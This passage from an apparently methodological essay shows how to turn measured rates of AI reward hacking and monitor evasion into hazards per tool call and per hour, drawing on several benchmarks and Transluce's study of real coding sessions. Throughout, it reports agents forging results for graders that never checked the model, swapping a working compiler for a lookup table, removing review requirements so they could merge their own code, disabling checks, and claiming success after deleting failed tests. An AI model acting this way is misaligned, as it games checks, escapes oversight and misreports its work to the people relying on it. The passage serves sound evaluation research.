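Thaman reports a mean hack rate of 8.1% for main chains of length five, and shows the rates for other lengths in a chart with a description of the trend. Dividing −ln(1 − 0.081) by five gives a hazard of 0.017 per subtask. The next table compares the described trend with the one a constant hazard of 0.017 would produce.

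| Chain length | Thaman's result | Implied hazard per subtask | Rate with a constant hazard of 0.017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Low | No exact rate | 1.7% and 3.3% |
| 3 and 4 | Moderate increase | Below 0.017 at length 4 | 4.9% and 6.5% |
| 5 | Sharp rise, to 8.1% | 0.017 | 8.1% |
| 6 | Level or slightly lower | At most 0.014 | 9.6% |
| 7 | Level or slightly lower | At most 0.012 | 11.2% |

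A constant hazard of 0.017 would add only 1.6 points between lengths four and five, which is too little to be a sharp rise, so the hazard at length four must be below 0.017. If the rate stayed at or below 8.1%, the hazard can't exceed 0.014 at length six or 0.012 at length seven. The implied hazard is therefore highest at length five, and a constant-hazard extrapolation would predict too little hacking from length four to five and too much from five to seven.

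Thaman attributes the jump to the hidden checks that begin with the fifth subtask, which make a shortcut relatively more attractive. The grader uses a hidden portion of the data in the data work, and unseen log entries, a memory limit that it measures, and unseen types of file corruption in the other three kinds of work. The jump appeared in all four kinds, which supports this explanation. If the hidden checks began with the second subtask, the jump might occur at length two.

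If 4% of four-subtask chains contained a hack (an assumed figure), the hazard would be about 0.010 for each of the first four subtasks and 0.044 for the fifth. The overall average of 0.017 would then be too high for the first four subtasks and too low for the fifth.

The chains also allowed a kind of cheating that isn't possible in single-stage jobs, which is to skip a demanding earlier subtask and forge its result. This was the most common exploit in the chains. In one five-part job, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, found that it never opened the trained model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file.

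Each model attempted only five chains per length, so there were 65 chains of length five. Five hacks among 65 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5% to 17%. (8.1% of 65 isn't a whole number, so Thaman probably calculated the mean another way.) A sample this small can't reliably distinguish a plateau at 8.1% from a continued rise to 11.2%.

A second set of small tasks, such as validating dates and email addresses, showed a similar trend, but the mean rate at length five was only 2.3%. That is a hazard of 0.005 per subtask, less than a third of the hazard for the main chains. The rate therefore depends on the type of subtask as well as the number.

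The benchmark offers one more test, over a shorter distance. Thaman made a hard version of each subtask with more data, more decoys and tighter limits, but the same opportunities to hack. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls for the standard version and 23 for the hard one. With a constant hazard per honest tool call, the summed hazard should grow by a factor of 23/12, or 1.9:

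| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks, predicted | Hard tasks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 21.4% | 19.6% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.5% | 15.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 7.3% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |

The predictions are within three percentage points for the seven models that hacked most, but too low for all six that hacked least. Chance may explain part of this, since the confidence interval for DeepSeek-V3's 0.6% reaches 2.6%, but all six errors are in the same direction. A rate near zero on easy tasks is a poor basis for prediction, because a measured rate of zero converts to zero at any length. The good predictions for the other seven models suggest that extrapolating to twice the length is much safer than extrapolating to 40 times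 the length. They don't prove that the hazard per tool call is constant, because the hard tasks differed from the easy ones in more than length.

Extrapolating from this benchmark to runs of several hours works badly. The 13 models' overall rates average 4.6%. Even if every run used its full 15 minutes, a constant hazard would predict hacks in 31% of two-hour runs and 85% of ten-hour runs. Desai and colleagues found attempted hacks in 13.8% of SWE-Marathon runs, whose time limits fall in that range. This isn't a clean test, because the two benchmarks used different models and tasks and the SWE-Marathon team looked for loopholes and fixed them in advance, but it is still a reason to distrust the 85% prediction.

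### SpecBench and the size of the program

SpecBench provides more evidence that length matters. Zhao and colleagues had agents write 30 programs, ranging from a 1,500-line JSON parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The abstract reports that the gap between visible and hidden test scores grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body gives about 27 points and specifies that this is the increase in the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

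Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21), so it is a rough guide for any single program. The trend is still steep enough that an agent with a small gap on a parser may have a larger one on a compiler.

The gap between visible and hidden test scores can't be converted into a hazard rate, because it doesn't measure how many hacks occurred or how likely they were. In one run, an agent built a database that passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each type of query, and the pieces didn't work together. Zhao and colleagues include such cases in their measure of reward hacking but don't consider this one deliberate, and they found deliberate exploits to be rare. Weaker models also had larger gaps, which suggests that the measure partly reflects limited ability.

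Lines of code are also a poor substitute for time. The largest reference solution has over 70 times as many lines as the smallest, but the agents' tree searches, in which they tried and improved several versions of a program, typically took two to four hours. The length effect therefore mostly reflects the size of the job, since run time varied little. Calculating an hourly rate would require dividing the number of runs with a deliberate exploit by the total hours across all runs, counting each run only until its first exploit, or until its end if it had none.

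One part of the study follows the same jobs over time. As the agents kept revising their programs, the typical gap never disappeared, and the worst gaps often grew. One such search produced the compiler that was really a lookup table. An earlier version was a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it for its higher visible score. An evaluator who stopped the search at the earlier version would have recorded no reward hacking. A single case can't establish that the risk of hacking rises as a run continues, but it shows how extra time can lead an agent to replace a genuine solution with a hack.

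### A range for longer runs

Interpolating between two tested lengths is reasonable. If the agent hacks in 3.9% of one-hour runs and 9.8% of eight-hour runs on comparable tasks, the rate for four-hour runs should be between them. A complementary log-log regression with a free multiplier for length gives 7.3%. The true rate in the mixed example is 8.6%, so this estimate is much closer than the 14.8% predicted from one-hour runs alone. Interpolation can still miss where a sudden change occurs. Testing the benchmark's chains only at lengths one and seven would have hidden the jump at five.

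Beyond the longest tested length, a range is more honest than a single figure. The lower end comes from a used-up model, which assumes that every run the agent was going to hack already contains a hack by then. The rate therefore stays where it is. The upper end comes from a constant hazard. If *p* is the rate at the longest tested length *T*, the range for a run of length *L* is

from *p* to 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*L*/*T*)

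For the example in which a tenth of the tasks have a loophole, the range for 40-hour runs depends heavily on how long the tests were:

| Longest tested run | Observed rate | Range for 40-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.9% | 3.9% to 80% |
| 2 hours | 6.3% | 6.3% to 73% |
| 4 hours | 8.6% | 8.6% to 60% |
| 8 hours | 9.8% | 9.8% to 40% |
| 20 hours | 10.0% | 10% to 19% |

The true rate of 10% is inside every range, but the first few ranges are too wide to be much use for planning. A few 20-hour tests, if they are enough to estimate a rate, would help more than thousands of extra one-hour tests.

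The upper end of the range is at most *L*/*T* times the lower end, where *L* is the length of the run and *T* is the length of the longest test. If the run is twice as long as the longest test, the ends differ by at most a factor of two, which many readers could accept. They can differ by up to a factor of 40 for a run 40 times as long, and the range then mostly reflects how little is known about runs of that length.

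Sampling error widens the range further. If 10 of 100 eight-hour runs contain hacks, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 5% to 18%. Applying the used-up model to the lower limit and the constant model to the upper limit gives a range of 5% to 62% for 40-hour runs.

The planned work can indicate which end of the range is more likely. A single deliverable with one set of tests is closer to the used-up model, while a series of deliverables, each with its own tests, is closer to the constant one. If the evaluator ran each task several times, the share of tasks hacked at least once gives an estimate within the range.

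The true rate could be above the upper end if the hazard rises during a run, which is plausible because an agent may need hours to find a loophole, run out of honest options, or reach work that it can't check. If the rate is 9.8% at eight hours and the hazard rises along a Weibull curve with an assumed *k* of 1.5, 69% of 40-hour runs will contain a hack, compared with 40% under a constant hazard. The true rate could also be below the lower end if the longer jobs have fewer loopholes than the tested ones. Evaluators can check for a rising hazard by comparing the hourly rate of first hacks in the first and second halves of their longest runs, counting only runs that are still clean. If the rate is higher in the second half, the constant-hazard figure is probably too low.

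## A full conversion with real counts, and what a report must state

Transluce's August 2026 study of real coding sessions, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, is a good one to convert in full because it gives its counts and more than half of its sessions come from a public dataset of known size. It found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 public sessions. That is about three cases per 10,000 tool calls, or one per 30 hours of agent work, and both figures could easily be off by a factor of two.

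### How Transluce found the cases

The public sessions come from the dataset in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which was collected from open-source developers who had installed a tool that logs their agent sessions. In each session, the developer usually gives several prompts and the agent works after each one. A session can therefore cover more than one task, but the calculation below treats it as a single run.

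Monitor evasion means that the agent weakened a check or review of its work without the user's permission. Claude Opus 5 judged every transcript against a written rubric. To flag a transcript, it had to find a check that applied to the work, identify something the agent did to weaken it, and rule out that the user had knowingly agreed. It marked sessions without such a check as clean. Skipping a check counted as monitor evasion even if the agent ran the check later.

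A case was severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching the main version of a project. In one severe case, an agent removed a project's requirement that new code be reviewed and approved before merging, merged its own code and then restored the requirement. In a milder case, an agent saved its changes with an option that skips the project's automatic checks, but a person still had to approve the changes before they took effect.

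Transluce mainly tried to avoid false alarms among the severe cases. Its staff tested the rubric on 100 random sessions, read the cases flagged as severe and rewrote the rubric. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it, and revised the rubric again where the two models disagreed. The rubric also tells the judge not to call a case severe when the evidence is unclear. These steps probably make the judge more likely to miss a severe case than to wrongly label a case severe, but Transluce doesn't report a sensitivity or specificity.

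The 1.9% rate mostly describes one model, since Claude Opus 4.6 ran 3,928 of the 4,990 sessions. Baumann and colleagues also point out that the logging tool doesn't save a session if the developer abandons the agent's work entirely, so most failed sessions are missing. If agents evade checks more often when they are failing, the rate for all sessions would be higher.

### Monitor evasion and reward hacking

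Monitor evasion overlaps with reward hacking mainly in grader tampering. The rubric covers deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code, loosening a test until it passes, and lowering the share of code that tests must cover. It doesn't count repairing a test that was wrong. One agent wrote a loop that switched off type checking (an automatic search for certain programming errors) in test files across two directories, because it reasoned that this would be quicker than fixing the errors.

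But many cases involve no score. An agent that merges its own code without the required review has broken a rule about who decides, even if the code is good. So has an agent that writes log entries reserved for an independent reviewer.

The rubric also misses test special-casing and solution retrieval, two of the three main forms of reward hacking. An agent that special-cases the tests leaves them unchanged, so the rubric doesn't count it as weakening a check.

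Transluce doesn't say how many of the severe cases involved tests, so the 1.9% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the reward hacking rate. The rates below are for severe monitor evasion, but the same steps would work for a count of reward hacks.

The study also found severe overselling, meaning claims of success that the evidence didn't support, in 1.8% of sessions. Adding the two rates would count a session twice if it contained both behaviors. In one example, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the tests.

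### The rate per tool call and per hour

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) report exact totals of 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls for a release of SWE-chat. Transluce judged 4,990 sessions, so the calculation assumes that those sessions had the same average length as the full set.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a severe case | 1.9% of 4,990 | about 95 |
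| Hazard per session | −ln(1 − 0.019) | 0.0192 |
| Tool calls per session | 355,942 / 5,851 | 60.8 |
| Hazard per tool call | 0.0192 / 60.8 | 0.00032 |
| Prompts per session | about 63,000 / 5,851 | 10.8 |
| Agent hours per session | 10.8 × 3.25 minutes (assumed) | 0.58 |
| Hazard per agent hour | 0.0192 / 0.58 | 0.033 |

The hazard per tool call is 3.2 first cases per 10,000 calls, or one in about 3,200. Dividing 95 by the estimated 303,600 calls gives almost the same figure, 3.1 per 10,000.

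The hourly figure is less reliable because it needs an assumed working time per prompt. Baumann and colleagues report that the agent worked for an average of 4.1 minutes after prompts about writing code and 2.4 minutes after prompts about understanding or testing it. The table uses the midpoint. Many prompts were of other kinds, such as debugging, and their working times could fall outside that range. If the agent worked for 2.4 minutes after every prompt, the hazard would be 0.045 per hour, or one case per 22 hours. At 4.1 minutes, it would be 0.026 per hour, or one case per 38 hours.

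Anyone with the data can replace these averages with exact lengths. The dataset card, SALT-NLP's *SWE-chat*, lists the number of tool calls, the duration, the user and the project for every session. The duration comes from the transcript's timestamps and probably includes time when the developer was reading or away, so an analyst should instead add up the agent's working time after each prompt.

### Which uncertainty widens the rate most

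Chance alone makes the count uncertain. The 95 observed cases are compatible with a long-run average of about 77 to 116 in a sample this size, which is 1.5% to 2.3% of sessions, or 2.6 to 3.9 cases per 10,000 tool calls.

The judge also misses cases. Assuming it raises no false alarms, the true number is about 106 if it catches 90% of cases and 190 if it catches half, so the rate would be 3.5 to 6.4 per 10,000 calls. The 50% to 90% range is an assumption, but it is close to the 42% to 89% that *ImpossibleBench* measured for two other judges.

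False alarms are probably a smaller problem. The same judge found severe evasion in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own work, so its false-alarm rate on sessions like those is almost certainly below 1%. But this was an easy test, because many coding sessions contain no required review, and a judge that follows the rubric can't flag a session without one.

The rate depends on the average session length, which is uncertain. About 6% of the SWE-chat sessions had no tool calls. If Transluce judged only sessions with tool calls, the average would be 65 calls and the rate 3.0. A reader without length data for SWE-chat might use the average of 45.6 calls from *AgentLogs* (2026), a much larger dataset of agent sessions on GitHub, and get a rate of 4.2.

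The other is the spread around the average, which matters little here. If 90% of sessions had 20 tool calls and the remaining 10% had 428, the average would still be 60.8, and with a constant hazard the rate would be 3.3 instead of 3.2. The spread matters more when a large share of runs contain a hack, as in the earlier example with one-hour and 19-hour runs.

The range of 2.6 to 3.9 also assumes that the sessions are independent, which they clearly weren't. In Transluce's chart of severe cases by user, one person has 41 cases, two people have six each, five have two each and thirteen have one each. These add up to 76, about 19 fewer than the published rate implies, possibly because some sessions had no identified user. Transluce suggests that the person with 41 cases had so many because their sessions contained explicit rules for code review, which gave the agent more rules to break.

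Without that person's 41 cases, about 54 would remain, or 1.1% of the 4,990 sessions. Another sample of developers might include no users like this, or two or three. Three such users in the same number of sessions would bring the total to 177 cases, or 3.5%. If users like this turn up at random, at an average of one per sample, about 98% of samples will have between zero and three of them.

| What varies | Range | Severe cases per 10,000 tool calls | High end divided by low end |
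|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of session lengths | All equal, or the skewed mix above (assumed) | 3.2 to 3.3 | 1.04 |
| Average session length | 65 to 45.6 calls | 3.0 to 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Chance in the count | 77 to 116 cases | 2.6 to 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% to 50% (assumed) | 3.5 to 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Users with very many cases | None to three (assumed) | 1.8 to 5.9 | 3.3 |
| What counts as a case | Severe only, or any severity | 3.2 to 26 | 8.3 |

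The last row reflects a choice of definition, not a statistical error. Transluce found monitor evasion of some severity in 14.7% of the sessions, and a reader who cares about every weakened check should start from that rate. The choice of definition changes the answer far more than any of the other rows. Among those, the presence or absence of a single kind of user matters most, and the usual confidence interval for 95 cases in 4,990 sessions doesn't account for it.

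Together, the uncertainties from chance and sensitivity give a range of 2.8 to 7.8 per 10,000 tool calls, and including the uncertainty in average length widens it to 2.7 to 10. This range is somewhat too wide, since all three errors are unlikely to be at their extremes in the same direction. Even so, "between three and ten per 10,000 tool calls" is a fairer summary of this study than 3.2.

### What a small count can show

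The precision of a rate depends mostly on the number of events. With 95 cases, the count is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 from one end of the range to the other, whether they came from 5,000 sessions or 500,000. With only a few events, the uncertainty is much larger:

| Events observed | 95% range for the long-run average | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 7.2 |
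| 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 | 2.5 |
| 95 | 77 to 116 | 1.5 |

Dividing the range by the number of runs gives a range for the per-run rate if that rate is low, and dividing it by the hours of exposure gives a range for the hourly rate.

Gray Swan's 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra may come from one hack in 125 runs, which is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.02% to 4.4%. If another agent hacked five times in 125 runs, its observed rate would be five times as high, at 4%, but this would be only weak evidence that it was more likely to hack. If the two agents were equally likely to hack, each of the six hacks would be equally likely to have come from either one, and a split of five to one or more uneven would happen about one time in five.

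When an evaluator finds no events in *n* runs, the estimated rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. The usual approach is to find the highest rate *p* that could plausibly have produced no events. Setting the chance that all *n* runs are clean, (1 − *p*)^*n*, to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If Transluce found no cases in its own 3,671 sessions, the upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by 3,671, or 0.08%. One case would also round to 0.0%, but would raise the upper limit to about 0.13%. A report should therefore give the count as well as the percentage.

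The rule also applies to hours of exposure. Assuming Transluce's own sessions were as long as those in SWE-chat, they contained about 2,100 agent hours. Zero cases in that time would put the upper limit at 0.14 per 100 hours, compared with an estimate of 3.3 for SWE-chat.

Chance can't explain the gap between the two groups of sessions, since a rate of 1.9% would have produced about 70 severe cases in Transluce's own work. Transluce's sessions may have had fewer checks to evade, or different users and tasks. The published rates don't separate these explanations, so they don't show that the agents were more honest at Transluce.

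### Repeated runs of the same scenario

The range for one hack in 125 runs is too narrow if some runs repeat a scenario, because repeats aren't independent. If an evaluator runs each scenario five times, the last four runs provide less information than four runs of new scenarios would.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this, which they also use when they interview several people in each household. If each scenario has *m* runs and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is *r*, then

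effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of zero, repeats are as good as new scenarios. With a correlation of 1, every repeat gives the same result as the first run, and only the number of scenarios counts. For 25 scenarios:

| Correlation (assumed) | 5 runs each, 125 in total | 50 runs each, 1,250 in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 1,250 |
| 0.2 | 69 | 116 |
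| 0.5 | 42 | 49 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten times as many runs add the equivalent of only seven independent ones. An evaluator with a fixed budget who wants a precise overall rate should therefore add scenarios before repeats. A few repeats still help show whether the hacks come from a handful of vulnerable tasks.

The smaller effective number of runs also raises the upper limit on the hacking rate when no hacks occur. With no hacks in 125 independent runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.4%. If the 125 runs are equivalent to only 42 independent ones, the limit is about 7%.

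Real sessions are correlated too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 between SWE-chat sessions in the same project. They measured other things, such as how far an agent departed from its stated plan, but severe monitor evasion may well cluster similarly. If the 4,990 judged sessions were spread evenly over the dataset's 205 projects, they would be equivalent to about 1,100 to 1,700 independent ones. The true number is probably lower, because a single project supplied nearly a fifth of the dataset.

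An analyst can avoid estimating the correlation by repeatedly resampling whole scenarios at random, with replacement, and recalculating the rate each time. The spread of these rates reflects the differences between scenarios. For real sessions, the analyst would resample whole users or projects. This method requires results for each scenario, which an overall percentage doesn't provide.

### What a report must state

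Most of the assumptions in this conversion would have been unnecessary if Transluce had published its verdicts in a table with one row per session, next to the lengths. An evaluator can publish a table like that for a benchmark without releasing the transcripts, which may contain test answers. A report that others can normalize needs the following:

- The number of events and the number of runs, with the definition of an event. Attempted, submitted and rewarded hacks need separate counts, and so do severe and mild cases.
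- The lengths of the runs, separately for those with a hack and those without, in steps and in agent hours. Human times for the tasks should be included where they exist, with estimates marked as such.
- The step and time of the first event in each run. This has to come from the log, since the agent's own closing report isn't a substitute. In SWE-chat, those reports mentioned only about one action in eleven.
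- The number of runs and events for each task, or for each user or project in a study of real work.
- The detector's sensitivity and specificity at several run lengths, and how the evaluator measured them. *Classifier context rot* found that three leading models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first.
- The exact instructions, including any warning against cheating, and what the agent had access to, such as the internet, the version history, and the test files. The report should also name the harness and the limits on time, steps or tokens.
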